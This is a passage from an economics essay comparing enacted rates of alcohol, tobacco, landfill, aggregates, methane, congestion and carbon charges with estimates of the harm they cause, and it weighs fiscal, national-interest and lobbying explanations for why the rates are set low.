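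Britain has charged alcohol duty by strength since August 2023, which makes it easier to tax the drinks that heavy drinkers favour. But the duty on ordinary cider is still less than half that on beer of the same strength.

### Rising tobacco taxes and falling alcohol taxes

The US federal cigarette tax was 8 cents a pack from 1951 to the end of 1982. It rose to 16 cents in 1983, 20 cents in 1991 and 24 cents in 1993, and later to 39 cents. Health care bills in 1994 would have raised it to between 69 cents and $2, and President Clinton later proposed adding $1.50, mainly to discourage young smokers, but these proposals failed. The biggest increase came in 2009, when Congress added nearly 62 cents to pay for children's health insurance (Congressional Research Service, *The Cigarette Tax Increase to Finance SCHIP*). In 2021, House Democrats proposed doubling the rate to about $2, but it is still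 $1.01, which is almost exactly the 1951 rate adjusted for inflation.

The states account for most of the real increase in cigarette taxes. In 1965, the year after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, state and local governments raised cigarette taxes 23 times, about twice as often as in any of the previous 14 years. The median state tax rose from 34 cents in 2000 to $1.57 in 2017. Pew Charitable Trusts identified improving public health and raising revenue as the two main motives.

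Federal alcohol taxes last rose in January 1991. Shortly before that, the Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Taxation of Tobacco, Alcoholic Beverages, and Motor Fuels* analysed a uniform tax of 25 cents per ounce of pure alcohol, or 15 cents a drink. Congress chose lower rates. It doubled the beer tax to $18 a barrel, increased the tax on table wine from 17 cents a gallon to $1.07, and raised the tax on spirits by 8%. These increases were part of a deficit-reduction law, although Newhouse and Keeler had argued for an increase on other grounds. Prices have risen about 2.4-fold since then, so the beer tax would now need to be about $43 a barrel to match its 1991 value.

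Congress then cut the rates for many producers starting in 2018 and made the cuts permanent in 2020. Large brewers now pay $16 a barrel on their first 6 million barrels. Small brewers pay $3.50 a barrel, or about 1 cent a beer, on their first 60,000 barrels. The rate on a distiller's first 100,000 proof gallons fell from $13.50 per proof gallon to $2.70, or 2.5 cents a drink.

If legislatures had followed the estimates of external cost, alcohol taxes would have risen and cigarette taxes might have stayed low. Legislatures did roughly the reverse, partly for political reasons. The tobacco tax increases make more sense as a response to the harm smokers do to themselves and as a convenient way to fund health care. Concern for users can't explain the alcohol rates, because heavy drinkers also harm themselves badly.

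## Taxes whose rates were set from an estimate of harm

Legislatures set most petrol, alcohol and tobacco tax rates without measuring harm. The British government, by contrast, commissioned studies of external cost before it taxed landfill in 1996 and quarrying in 2002. The rates for the US methane charge of 2022 and New York's congestion toll did not come directly from estimates of harm, but they were closer to such estimates than most rates were.

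### The British landfill tax

Landfills give off methane, and their neighbours put up with smells and lorries. In March 1994 a minister told Parliament that the environment department had commissioned a report on the external costs of landfill and incineration to help it decide on a levy (Hansard 1994). The UK landfill tax began in October 1996 at £7 a ton for active waste, which includes most household rubbish, and £2 for inactive waste such as rubble. It was expected to raise £450 million a year (Hansard 1996). The government used the money to cut the main rate of employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax, by 0.2 percentage points, according to Waste360's *Tax Aims To Reduce U.K. Landfill Dependence*.

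The Mirrlees Review, a 2011 study of the British tax system, judged that the £7 rate was close to the best estimates of external cost. The enacted share was therefore about 1 at first, but it soon rose. The standard rate increased to £10 in April 1999 and then by £1 a year until 2004, as edie's *Landfill tax raised to encourage alternative waste disposal* reported. From 2008 the yearly increase was £8, and the official notes to the *Finance Act 2012* record a promise that the rate would not fall below £80 from 2014. It reached £126.15 in April 2025, according to 360 Environmental's *Landfill Tax*. Prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so the rate is more than eight times its original level after inflation.

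The Mirrlees Review called the then-current £40 rate of landfill tax, and the planned £80 rate, "several times greater than any reasonable estimate" of the external cost. The TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, quotes this assessment with approval in *Landfill tax*.

The government had stopped trying to match the tax to the external cost. A 1999 European directive required member states to send much less biodegradable household waste to landfill, and the tax became the main way to comply. HM Treasury's *Landfill Tax* (2021) describes the tax's primary objective as diverting waste from landfill. The tax, along with recycling schemes and regulations, has helped cut the waste that English councils send to landfill by 90% since 2000.

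A tax with that aim has to make landfill more expensive than the alternatives, regardless of how much harm landfill does. The TaxPayers' Alliance puts the median charge at an incinerator at £112 a ton and calculates that tax makes up about four fifths of the median cost of landfill. Without the tax, landfill would cost less than £30 a ton, so the tax has to exceed about £80 a ton to make incineration cheaper. Incinerators also emit carbon dioxide but don't pay the landfill tax.

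The estimates from the 1990s are probably too low now, mainly because economists have raised their estimates of climate damage. Using the models behind its $190 figure for carbon dioxide, EPA estimated that a ton of methane emitted in 2026 would cause $2,101 of damage in 2020 dollars, or roughly $2,650 (£2,000) in today's money. At that value, a ton of rubbish would have to leak about 63 kilograms of methane to justify the current £126 rate on climate grounds, but only about 7 kilograms to justify the original £7 rate, which is worth about £14 today. A landfill that captures most of its gas probably leaks an amount between the two, so the right rate is probably well above the 1996 rate and well below the current one.

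A high landfill tax also encourages people to dispose of waste illegally, so where dumping is easy, the best rate is below the external cost of landfill. HMRC, the British tax authority, estimated that misclassified waste and unauthorised sites cost it about £275 million in 2018–19, or 28% of the tax due. In a chapter for the Mirrlees Review, Fullerton, Leicester and Smith point out that free rubbish collection is better than a charge that leads to widespread dumping. They cite a study of Charlottesville, Virginia, where households began paying for each bag of rubbish. The researchers estimated that 28% of the apparent reduction in waste was illicit disposal.

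### The British aggregates levy

Aggregates are the sand, gravel and crushed rock that builders use for roads and concrete. The environment department hired the consultancy London Economics to estimate what quarrying them costs other people. The consultants used contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people what they would pay to avoid a harm that has no market price. Their survey covered 16 quarries, chosen to represent British quarries by type of rock, scale of output and population density, according to Hansard (2000).

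The average was about £1.80 a ton. It covered noise, dust, vibration, lost wildlife and spoiled views, according to the budget text in Accountancy Age's *Tackling the environmental costs of quarrying* (2000), which also cites wider public concern about quarries in national parks. The government called its approach cautious and chose a lower rate of £1.60. That is an enacted share of 0.89, which would leave about 1% of the original loss by the squared rule.

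The £1.80 figure is less reliable than this suggests. People who answer such surveys don't have to pay what they say they would. The figure is also an average, and the marginal cost may be lower because, although lorry traffic rises with output, a quarry spoils the view about as much in a slow year as in a busy one.

Harm also varies between quarries, and quarrying a ton of rock in a national park presumably does more harm than quarrying a ton at an isolated pit. Ministers told Parliament that the survey method could not produce robust estimates for individual quarries. They chose a single rate to keep the levy simple and give builders a clear reason to use other materials, according to Hansard (2001).

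The levy took effect in 2002 and applied to imports as well as British output. Ministers promised to return all the revenue to business through a cut of 0.1 percentage points in employers' National Insurance and a £35 million fund for areas affected by quarrying (Hansard, 2001). The expected revenue was £385 million, according to edie.

According to the Scottish Government, the rate rose to £1.95 in 2008 to account for inflation. It rose to £2 a year later and stayed there for 15 years. The CBI, a business lobby group, reports that the government began raising it with inflation again in 2024 and that it has reached £2.16. The original estimate of £1.80 would be about £3.60 in today's money, so the enacted share has fallen to 0.6, and about 16% of the loss remains. The local fund, which had received up to 10% of the revenue, also ended. The quarrying industry asked for a replacement in the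 Mineral Products Association's *MPA Proposal for a New Aggregates Levy Community Fund (ALCF) in England* (2017).

The government also wanted the levy to encourage builders to use recycled material. Fullerton and colleagues argue that this isn't a good reason for a higher rate if the government can tax waste disposal directly, which Britain already did. A tax on new materials then only has to cover the harm from digging them up.

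### The US methane charge

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 created the first direct US federal charge on greenhouse gas emissions. Oil and gas companies were to pay $900 for each ton of methane they emitted above a threshold in 2024, $1,200 in 2025 and $1,500 from 2026.

The enacted share is 0.57 when the final rate is compared with EPA's estimate of $2,650 for a ton emitted in 2026. EPA's estimate of $1,600 is closer to the final rate, but it is for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. The law doesn't raise the charge with inflation, while EPA's estimate rises to $2,754 in 2020 dollars for a ton emitted in 2034. If inflation averages 2% a year until then, the share will have fallen to about 0.37.

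Congress can't have taken the rate from EPA's report, which came out 15 months after the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2026) converts $1,500 to $54 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent, which it notes is comparable to the rates in other recent bills. The conversion makes the charge look much lower relative to the harm than it is, since $54 is a fifth of EPA's current figure for carbon dioxide. The conversion counts a ton of methane as 28 tons of carbon dioxide, based on warming over a century, but EPA's estimates imply a ratio of about 10, because methane leaves the air much sooner and so does far less damage in later centuries.

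The charge would have applied to only a small part of the industry's emissions. Companies owed nothing for a facility that reported less than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Larger facilities had a free allowance equal to a share of the gas they sent to market: 0.2% for production sites, 0.11% for transmission and 0.05% for most other facilities. A company could then offset emissions above the allowance at one facility against an unused allowance at another. The table shows EPA's estimates of the emissions that remained at each step.

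| Emissions still subject to the charge | Facilities | Million tons of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| All reported by the covered types of facility | 2,112 | 58.8 |
| After the 25,000-ton threshold | 954 | 39.2 |
| After the free allowances | about 507 | 26.9 |
| After offsetting within companies | about 364 | 19.9 |

Facilities of these types emitted 188 million tons in 2022, according to EPA's national inventory, which also counts small sites that don't have to report. The charge therefore covered about 11% of their emissions. A rate of $1,500 on that fraction averages about $160 per ton across all their methane, or 6% of the estimated harm.

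The allowances worked like China's free permits. They grew with the amount of gas sold, so a company had a reason to fix leaks but almost none to sell less gas. EPA expected 99.7% of the reductions to come from better equipment and practices. Offsetting weakened the incentive to cut emissions less than it might seem, because a company that still owed money would save $1,500 for each ton it cut, even at a facility below its allowance.

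The law also exempted facilities that complied with federal methane regulations, provided those regulations were in force in every state and cut emissions enough. EPA initially expected the exemption to begin in 2029 at the earliest.

No company has paid the charge. EPA issued the implementing rule in November 2024, both houses of Congress passed a resolution rejecting it in February 2025, and President Trump signed the resolution on 14 March. The underlying law still required EPA to collect the charge, but the resolution barred the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule. In July 2025 Congress moved the start date from 2024 to 2034. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, cites a projection that the charge would have raised $7.2 billion over the decade from 2025.

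By 2034, the charge may apply to only about 20 facilities, most of them offshore, because the regulations that trigger the exemption could be in force from about 2030. EPA has also proposed suspending emissions reporting by oil and gas companies until 2034, which would remove the data needed to calculate what they owe.

### New York's congestion toll

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's subway and buses, planned to charge most cars $15 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street at busy times. Governor Kathy Hochul suspended the plan in June 2024, a few weeks before it was due to start. Trotter (2026), in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*, attributes the suspension to the political controversy Trump had created around the toll. Hochul later revived the plan at $9, and charging began on 5 January 2025.

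The size of New York's $9 congestion toll has more to do with revenue than with measured delay. New York wanted the toll to help raise $15 billion for transit (NYC Comptroller, 2025). It may still be close to the external cost of driving in the zone. At the national average of 22 cents a mile implied by Black and colleagues' IMF paper, $9 would cover the external cost of about 40 miles, and a car may travel only a few miles inside the zone. But those miles are on some of the busiest streets in the country, where the external cost per mile is probably higher than average.

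Applying the paper's multiple of four to the driver's own delay gives a better comparison. Suppose a car travels 3 miles inside the zone at 7 miles an hour, instead of the 15 it could do on emptier streets. Its driver loses about 14 minutes, so other people lose about 55. If their time is worth $20 an hour, the car does about $18 of harm. The enacted share would be 0.8 for the original toll and 0.5 for the toll New York adopted. By the squared rule, lowering the toll would have raised the remaining loss from about 3% to 25%. The speeds and the value of time are illustrative, and a shorter trip could bring the harm below $9.

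According to *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll* (Uebelacker, 2026), the toll raised $500 million for trains and buses in 2025. *Federal Judge Rules Trump Can't Kill Congestion Pricing* (Streetsblog New York City, 2026) reports fewer cars in the zone, faster traffic and less pollution. Streetsblog strongly supports the toll, but these are the effects one would expect.

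The Trump administration tried to withdraw federal approval of the toll in February 2025 and later threatened to withhold highway funds. In March 2026 Judge Lewis Liman ruled that the administration had no authority to end the program. In July an appeals court rejected two suburban counties' request to pause the toll. The administration has appealed Liman's ruling, arguing that a federal agency can reconsider its own approvals (Colon 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King In Latest Bid to End Congestion*). In November 2026 the case was still open and drivers were still paying the toll.

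### Why some of these rates lasted

| Charge | Who paid | Use of the revenue | Second goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landfill tax, standard rate | Councils and businesses, through landfill operators | Payroll tax cut | Legal limits on landfill | Rose more than eightfold after inflation |
| Landfill tax, lower rate | Mainly builders | Payroll tax cut | Little | About the same after inflation |
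| Aggregates levy | Quarry firms and their customers | Payroll tax cut and a local fund | More recycling | Fell by more than a quarter after inflation |
| Methane charge | A few hundred oil and gas facilities | None specified | Shared with regulations that would replace it | Postponed before anyone paid |
| New York toll | Drivers entering central Manhattan | Trains and buses | Transit funding | Cut by 40% before it began, then kept |

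No government seems to have changed any of these rates because a new study revised the estimate of harm. In Britain, the estimate influenced the opening rate, but what happened to the rate afterwards depended on other factors.

The two landfill rates come closest to a controlled comparison, because they belong to the same tax and the same operators collect them. The European targets applied to biodegradable waste but not to rubble. The standard rate rose from £7 to £126.15, while the lower rate rose from £2 to £4.05, which only kept up with inflation. Higher estimates of methane damage would also have justified a larger increase in the standard rate, but nowhere near this large. The second goal of meeting the legally binding European targets seems to explain most of the difference.

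Revenue helps to keep a tax in place if someone would notice losing it. The MTA would lose $500 million a year without the toll, and it went to court to keep the toll in place. British employers could benefit from their payroll tax cut without connecting it to the landfill tax, so the cut probably made the landfill tax easier to introduce but gave them little reason to defend it later. The Inflation Reduction Act offered the oil and gas industry $1.55 billion in grants, largely to help it cut methane emissions. Federal agencies had awarded $1.36 billion by December 2024, before any company had paid the methane charge, so the remaining grants gave the industry little reason to accept the charge.

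EPA estimated that the methane charge would raise the price of natural gas by at most 0.04%, so public anger about prices can't explain why Congress postponed it. The cost would have fallen mainly on a small number of companies, which had good reason to oppose it. But a tax can last even when its cost is concentrated in this way. The aggregates levy is equivalent to about 14% of the British quarrying industry's value added, according to the CBI, and it has been in place for 24 years.

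Democrats passed the methane charge without a single Republican vote, and Republicans who wanted to end it gained the power to do so when they won control of Congress and the presidency in 2024. In Britain, a Conservative government introduced the landfill tax, Labour raised it, and the coalition that followed kept raising it. New York's toll has opponents as determined as those of the methane charge, but so far the courts have held that the decision belongs to the state, whose transit system gets the money.

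## How much of the gap a well-meaning government would choose

A government that cared only about its own citizens could have reasons to tax carbon below EPA's estimate of about $270 in damage for a ton emitted in 2026. Its other taxes may already discourage work, and a carbon tax can make that worse. Most of the damage from its emissions falls on foreigners. It may also prefer to cut emissions with standards and subsidies. Only disregard for damage abroad could explain most of the gap, and actual carbon prices don't fit that explanation well.

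### Taxes that already discourage work

Bovenberg and de Mooij (1994), in *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation*, showed that the best pollution tax rate is typically below the harm the pollution causes. In the early 1990s, many economists had hoped that pollution taxes would bring a "double dividend" of a cleaner environment and revenue to pay for cuts in more damaging taxes, which would seem to justify a rate above the harm.

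In their model, identical households divide their time between work and leisure and their spending between a clean good and a dirty one. A wage tax already leads them to work too little. A pollution tax raises prices, so an hour's pay buys less. The government uses the revenue to cut the wage tax, but this doesn't fully make up for the higher prices, because people switch to the clean good, which reduces what the pollution tax raises. People therefore work a little less, and the government collects less wage tax.

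If a tax equals the harm, the squared rule implies that its last dollar does almost no good. Removing that dollar makes work slightly more rewarding, and each extra hour of work benefits everyone else by the wage tax paid on it. The best rate is therefore somewhat below the harm, assuming that people work more when their take-home pay rises, as most studies find.

In models like this one, the best rate follows a rule that the economist Agnar Sandmo derived in 1975:

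best tax = *marginal external cost* / *marginal cost of public funds*

The marginal cost of public funds is what society gives up when the government raises one more dollar. If raising that dollar also does 25 cents of damage by discouraging work, the cost is $1.25. With harm of $270, the best carbon tax is then $270 / 1.25 = $216, a fifth below the harm. Parry and Small's petrol tax formula also divides the harm by this cost.

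*Optimal Dynamic Carbon Taxes in a Climate–Economy Model with Distortionary Fiscal Policy* (Barrage 2020) found that the best carbon tax is 8–24% lower when the government's other taxes distort the economy. That would put it between $205 and $248, still about ten times the average price on covered emissions.

The rule covers only the amount by which the tax on a dirty good exceeds the tax on a clean one. Don Fullerton pointed out in *Second-Best Pollution Taxes* that this extra tax should be less than the harm, but the total tax on the dirty good can be more. Suppose a government raises its revenue from a 15% sales tax instead of a wage tax. A buyer of a $100 product that does $20 of damage might pay $15 of sales tax and a $16 pollution charge. The total of $31 exceeds the damage, even though the pollution charge is a fifth below it.

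### Why the reduction may vanish

De Mooij later helped show that governments may not need this reduction. If everyone were identical, as in the 1994 model, a government could charge each person the same fixed sum and would have no reason to tax wages. Real governments tax wages largely because some people earn far more than others. *Pigou meets Mirrlees* (Jacobs and de Mooij, 2015) therefore uses a model in which people differ in earning ability and the government cares about inequality.

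In this model, the government raises the wage tax until the next dollar of revenue does as much damage by discouraging work as it does good by reducing inequality. If the damage is 25 cents, the gain in equality is also worth 25 cents. The two cancel out, so the marginal cost of public funds is 1 and the best carbon tax equals the full harm of $270. The carbon tax should be lower than the harm if wage taxes are above this level, and higher than the harm if they are below it.

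The best tax can still differ from the harm for other reasons. A government can't tax leisure directly, so it may want to put higher taxes on things people use in their free time. Jacobs and de Mooij cite evidence that petrol is one of these in the United States but not in Britain. In Parry and Small's model, the adjustments for other taxes together raised the recommended petrol tax above the harm in both countries.

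Newer models of the US economy support the 2015 result. Douenne, Hummel and Pedroni (2026), in *Optimal Fiscal Policy in a Climate-Economy Model with Heterogeneous Households*, allowed for unequal households and found that tax distortions have a negligible effect on the best carbon tax and that inequality lowers it only slightly. In an earlier summary, Douenne put the effect of inequality at 4%. Douenne, Dyrda and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Climate Policy with Incomplete Markets*, added the risk of earnings losses that people can't insure against, and again found only a negligible adjustment.

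These models seem more realistic than the 1994 one, because inequality is a large part of why governments tax income. They suggest a reduction of 0–4%, and 24% is a reasonable upper limit.

Actual carbon prices don't follow the division rule either. The rule implies that countries whose other taxes do more damage should tax carbon less, but Norway and Sweden have high taxes overall and also some of the highest carbon prices in the world.

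A government that gives away pollution permits is in a weak position to cite the cost of public funds. Bovenberg and de Mooij point out that free permits amount to a lump-sum gift to the firms that receive them. If public funds are scarce, the government should sell the permits and use the proceeds to cut taxes on work.

### Counting only the damage at home

EPA's estimate of $270 a ton includes damage worldwide. *National social cost of carbon* (Hwang and Tol, 2025) divides the damage among 198 countries, using a version of one of the three models behind the old federal figure of $51. In its main case, a ton does $1.20 of damage to the United States and $8.40 worldwide. The worldwide figure is far below EPA's, partly because Hwang and Tol discount future welfare by 3% a year for impatience alone, while EPA uses 0.2%.

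The US bears about 14% of the damage, or about $27 of EPA's original $190 estimate. The world's average carbon price is close to that, at $21, so governments might be charging only for the harm to their own citizens.

The match is weaker than it looks, because 14% of the estimate is $39 in 2026 terms and the share varies widely with the assumptions. Other settings in Hwang and Tol's tables give 11% and 28%. For a ton emitted in 2030, EPA's two detailed models put damage inside the United States at $14 and $16, or 6–7% of the $230 worldwide. Another EPA model gives $37, or 16%, because it includes more kinds of damage, such as wildfire smoke and hurricane winds. These shares of $270 range from $16 to $76.

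The match also compares American damage with an average of other countries' prices, since the US government has no carbon price. If governments charged only for damage at home, each country's price should be close to its own share:

| | Own damage per ton (Hwang and Tol) | Share of world damage | Same share of $270 | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $3.90 | 46% | $125 | $12 |
| European Union | at most $1.50 | 18% | $48 | $85 |
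| United States | $1.20 | 14% | $39 | No federal price |
| Canada | $0.10 | 1% | $3 | $68, mainly for large industry |
| Sweden | $0.02 | 0.2% | Under $1 | $155 |
| India | −$0.55 | None | No tax | Permits without a price yet |

The EU figure adds up only the members that lose from warming. India gains in this model because extra carbon dioxide helps its crops. The figures for small countries are unreliable. Finland gains 37 cents a ton at one rate of impatience and loses 36 cents at another. But no likely error would explain Sweden's $155 price. China has the lowest price of any country in the table that has one, though by these estimates it should have the highest.

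If every country charged only for the damage its emissions do within its own borders, the average rate over all emissions would be roughly $50. Most of that would come from China, which produces about 30% of the world's emissions. The actual average, counting fuel taxes and subtracting subsidies, is $18.

National interest also can't explain low taxes on harm that falls within the country. US petrol taxes cover only about a third of Parry and Small's estimate of the costs of congestion, accidents and local pollution. The tax on an American beer is about 4% of the estimated harm to people outside the drinker's family, and nearly all of those people live in the United States.

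### EPA's case for counting the whole world

Damage abroad can harm Americans. EPA notes that 9 million US citizens live overseas, that US companies have over $6 trillion directly invested there, and that nearly 40% of the shares held by American pension funds are foreign. Floods in Thailand in 2011 interrupted the supply of computer parts and cost one American disk-drive manufacturer $199 million. The models behind the $14 and $16 figures leave out almost all such effects. One study that EPA cites attributes 16% of the expected US cost of climate change in 2100 to lost trade with developing countries. Adding that loss would raise the US-only figure by about a fifth, leaving it far below $270.

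EPA's stronger argument is that other countries may respond to what the United States does. It produces about 12% of the world's greenhouse gases, so if every government ignored harm to foreigners, no government would count the harm that the other 88% does to Americans.

Suppose each ton that the United States cuts leads other countries to cut *k* tons they would otherwise have emitted. At the 14% share, Americans gain $39 from every ton avoided anywhere:

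value to Americans of cutting one ton = $39 × (1 + *k*)

A purely self-interested US government should act as if the harm were about $77 a ton if *k* is 1, and the full $270 if *k* is 6.

The evidence on *k* is mixed. One study in EPA's review found that a country's adoption of carbon pricing makes others more likely to adopt it, and that the resulting cuts abroad may exceed those at home. Another found that other countries pledged 2.4 to 10.8 tons of cuts for every ton the United States pledged under the Paris Agreement. The United States didn't cause all of those pledges, so the figures probably overstate *k*. Singapore and South Africa still raised their carbon taxes in 2026, after the US government stopped using its own carbon estimate in 2025, which is weak evidence that other countries will act whatever the United States does. The EU's import charge gives other countries a more direct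 reason to act.

In Matthew Kotchen's 2018 model, which EPA also cites, the carbon price that best serves American interests is nearly 75% of worldwide damage, or about $200 a ton. This is the price the United States would want every country to adopt, so it suits a government that expects others to match its policy. A government that expected no other country to follow would choose a price much closer to $39 a ton.

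The answer also depends on the damage estimate. In earlier versions of their work, Bilal and Känzig put the damage to the United States alone at more than $200 a ton. If they are right, even a government that cared only about Americans and expected no response from other countries should charge far more than almost any country does.

### When standards and subsidies can replace a tax

Governments also cut emissions with fuel economy rules, renewable energy requirements and subsidies for electric cars. Whether these policies justify a lower tax depends on what each one does.

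A legal limit on whatever causes an external cost can reduce that cost as much as a tax would. In the brick market from the first section, a limit of 40,000 tons would raise the price to $60, just as the $20 tax did. Adding a tax of up to $20 would then not change anyone's purchases. It would only transfer up to $800,000 a year from the brickmakers to the treasury.

Most climate standards affect only some of the ways to cut emissions. A fuel economy rule makes new cars more efficient, but it also makes driving them cheaper and gives the owner of an old car no reason to drive less. Each ton still emitted does $270 of damage, so there is still a case for taxing it.

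Relying on one method to cut emissions also costs more than using several. Suppose that in each of two industries, the cost of cutting one more ton starts at zero and rises by $10 with every million tons cut. A tax of $50 a ton leads each industry to cut 5 million tons, at a total cost of $250 million. A standard that requires one industry to cut all 10 million tons costs $500 million, and the last ton costs $100.

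In *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2018), Kenneth Gillingham and James Stock collected estimates of what various policies cost per ton. EPA's $270 is about $200 in the 2017 dollars they used.

| US policy | Cost per ton of CO2 avoided, 2017 dollars |
|---|---|
| Limits on power station emissions (the Clean Power Plan, never in force) | $11 |
| Petrol tax | $18–47 |
| Limits on flaring methane | $20 |
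| Renewable electricity requirements | $0–190 |
| Wind power subsidies | $2–260 |
| Fuel economy standards | $48–310 |
| Home insulation for poor households | $350 |
| Electric car subsidies | $350–640 |
| Solar panel subsidies | $140–2,100 |

The flaring limits are cheap and act directly on emissions, so a government that uses them loses little by leaving those emissions untaxed. Insulation and electric car subsidies cost more per ton of emissions avoided than the estimated damage from a ton. A country that relies on them instead of a tax is paying a lot for part of what the tax would do, so a belief that the harm is small doesn't explain why it undercharges for emissions.

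These costs mostly leave out effects on later prices, as Gillingham and Stock stress. Early buyers of solar panels helped manufacturers learn to make them cheaply, which benefited later buyers everywhere. EPA cites an estimate that US tax incentives for three emerging technologies will eventually cut emissions abroad by 2.4 to 2.9 tons for every ton cut at home. At that ratio, a subsidy that costs $600 per ton avoided at home would cost $150–180 per ton avoided worldwide. *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change* (2024), by Hahn, Hendren and colleagues, finds that US subsidies for wind power and home solar panels generally deliver more than $2 of benefit per dollar of government cost, while most other subsidies deliver about $1.

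Learning is a good reason to subsidise new technology, but not to tax carbon less. The subsidy pays early buyers for the benefit they create for others, and a government still needs the tax to charge emitters for the harm they do.

Subsidies are also hard to reconcile with the argument about other taxes. If raising a dollar costs society $1.25, a $100 subsidy costs $125, so a government can't consistently say that public money is too scarce for a full carbon tax and then spend it on a substitute. A standard avoids that cost but raises no revenue. Jacobs and de Mooij argue that the lack of revenue is no drawback if the tax system is already well designed.

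Where a fixed number of permits limits emissions, other policies can lower the carbon price without cutting total emissions. A subsidised wind farm reduces the demand for permits, so their price falls and other firms emit more. The EU partly prevents this by withdrawing surplus permits, but some of the gap between the EU's carbon price and the estimated external cost may still reflect its members' spending on renewable energy.

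A government with no carbon price can still charge for carbon through its other taxes. According to *Implicit Carbon Prices* (2023), the best rates for those taxes then combine a part that raises revenue with a part that charges for carbon. These rates would make coal one of the most heavily taxed fuels, but governments tax it very lightly.

The United States once had the strongest case that it was using other policies in place of a carbon tax. But federal tax credits for buying electric cars ended in September 2025, and EPA has since repealed the basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. The federal government has not enacted a carbon tax to make up for these changes.

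### What remains of the carbon gap

With an average charge of $18 a ton, the gap is $252. To estimate the role of standards and subsidies, suppose they act like a $50 charge on half of all emissions, or $25 a ton on average. This guess is probably generous, because most of these policies don't reduce the right tax on the remaining emissions.

| Reason for a lower tax | Rate it would justify | Part of the gap explained | What remains |
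|---|---|---|---|
| Other taxes, if households are unequal | $259–270 | $0–11 | $241–252 |
| Other taxes, in Barrage's model | $205–248 | $22–65 | $187–230 |
| Standards and subsidies | $245 | $25 | $227 |
| US damage only, no response abroad | $39 | $231 | $21 |
| Every country's own damage only | about $50 | about $220 | about $32 |
| US damage only, if others match its policy | about $200 | about $70 | about $180 |

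A government that counted worldwide damage, lowered the rate by 4% because of inequality and took full credit for its other policies would still charge about $234. That leaves 86% of the gap unexplained. If it cared only about its own citizens but expected other countries to match its policy, it would charge about $170, and 60% of the gap would remain unexplained. Only governments that ignored damage to foreigners and expected no response from other countries would choose rates close to today's average. Even then, China would charge about ten times its current price and Sweden almost nothing.

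## Why legislatures choose low rates

Politics probably explains much of the gap beyond what a well-meaning government would choose. Either the firms that would pay a tax persuade the government to keep it low, or voters refuse to accept a high one. In a simple model of lobbying, the tax rises in proportion when economists raise their estimate of the harm. If voters will only pay a fixed sum, a higher estimate doesn't change the tax.

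### A government that weighs industry profits

*Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) models politicians who want both campaign contributions and satisfied voters. Interest groups offer them money for favourable trade policy. *Political Internalization of Economic Externalities* (Aidt, 1997) adapts the model to pollution. In equilibrium, a policy change worth an extra dollar to an industry brings the government an extra dollar of contributions, so the government behaves as though it cared directly about the industry's profits.

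In a simple model, an industry emits *x* tons, each ton causes *d* dollars of harm, and the tax is *t* dollars a ton. The industry sells at a fixed world price, so it can't pass the tax on to customers.

Raising a tax of *t* dollars per ton by one dollar takes about *x* dollars from firms that emit *x* tons and gives it to the treasury, so society as a whole neither gains nor loses from the transfer. If the increase cuts emissions by *m* tons and each ton does *d* dollars of harm, society avoids *md* dollars of harm and gives up output that was worth *mt* dollars more than it cost to make. Welfare rises by *m*(*d* − *t*) dollars.

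The government gives welfare a weight of *a* and industry profits an additional weight of 1. It raises the tax until the weighted gain in welfare equals the loss to the firms:

*a* × *m*(*d* − *t*) = *x*

Let *e* be the percentage by which emissions fall when the tax rises by 1%. Then *m* = *ex*/*t*, and substituting this gives:

*t* = *d* × *ae* / (1 + *ae*)

If *a* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, the tax is a third of the harm, and by the squared rule 44% of the original loss remains. If *a* is 4, with *e* unchanged, the tax is two thirds of the harm. The tax is also lower when firms respond less to it, because it then mostly moves money from the firms to the treasury. Firms will fight that transfer hard, and society gains little from it.

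If *e* is constant, the enacted share is the same whether a ton does $20 of damage or $2,000, because the harm *d* doesn't appear in the fraction. The result changes if *e* varies with the tax. Suppose emissions are 60 million tons with no tax and fall by 1 million tons for each dollar of tax, and *a* is 4. The tax is then zero if the harm is $15 a ton, $6.67 if it is $20, and $20 if it is $30, so the enacted share rises with the harm. Below $15, the industry gets a subsidy, which Aidt also found possible for a well-organised industry. In both versions, a higher estimate of harm should raise the tax at least in proportion.

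Aidt also considered an environmental lobby. If its members make up a fraction *s* of the population and lobby only over the harm they suffer themselves, the formula becomes *t* = *d* × *e*(*a* + *s*) / (1 + *ae*). With *a* at 1, *e* at 0.5 and a fifth of the population in the lobby, the enacted share rises from 0.33 to 0.4. If the members lobby over the harm to everyone, the share rises to 0.67 instead.

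The model does not easily fit actual carbon prices. The average price on covered emissions is 0.08 times EPA's estimate, which requires *ae* to be about 0.087. If *e* is 0.5, *a* is 0.17, so the government would care almost six times as much about profits as about welfare, which is hard to believe. Economists who fitted the trade version of the model to 1983 data on American import protection found that the government gave welfare many times the weight of contributions.

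A smaller *e* would give a more plausible value of *a*. A carbon price of $21 is about 3% of the price of a $1.50 litre of petrol. If fuel use falls by half the percentage that the price rises, doubling the carbon price cuts fuel use by less than 2%. Then *e* is a little under 0.02 and *a* is about 5. But *e* would grow as the tax became a larger part of the price, so the enacted share would no longer be constant.

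There is a bigger problem with applying the model to petrol, which is that drivers pay most of a petrol tax. If firms bear only a fraction *f* of a tax and their customers bear the rest, the formula becomes:

*t* = *d* × *ae* / (*f* + *ae*)

With *f* at 0.2 and the other values as before, the enacted share is 0.71, because an industry that can pass on four fifths of a tax has much less reason to pay politicians to stop it. The weight on welfare should be the same for every industry in a country, as the NBER's *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* explains for trade policy. The differences between American taxes on beer, petrol and cigarettes would then have to come from how organised the payers are and how much they respond to price. Cigarette makers are few and rich, yet cigarettes have the highest enacted share of the three. Industry lobbying alone therefore seems too weak to explain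 low taxes on things that ordinary people buy.

### Why firms prefer rules

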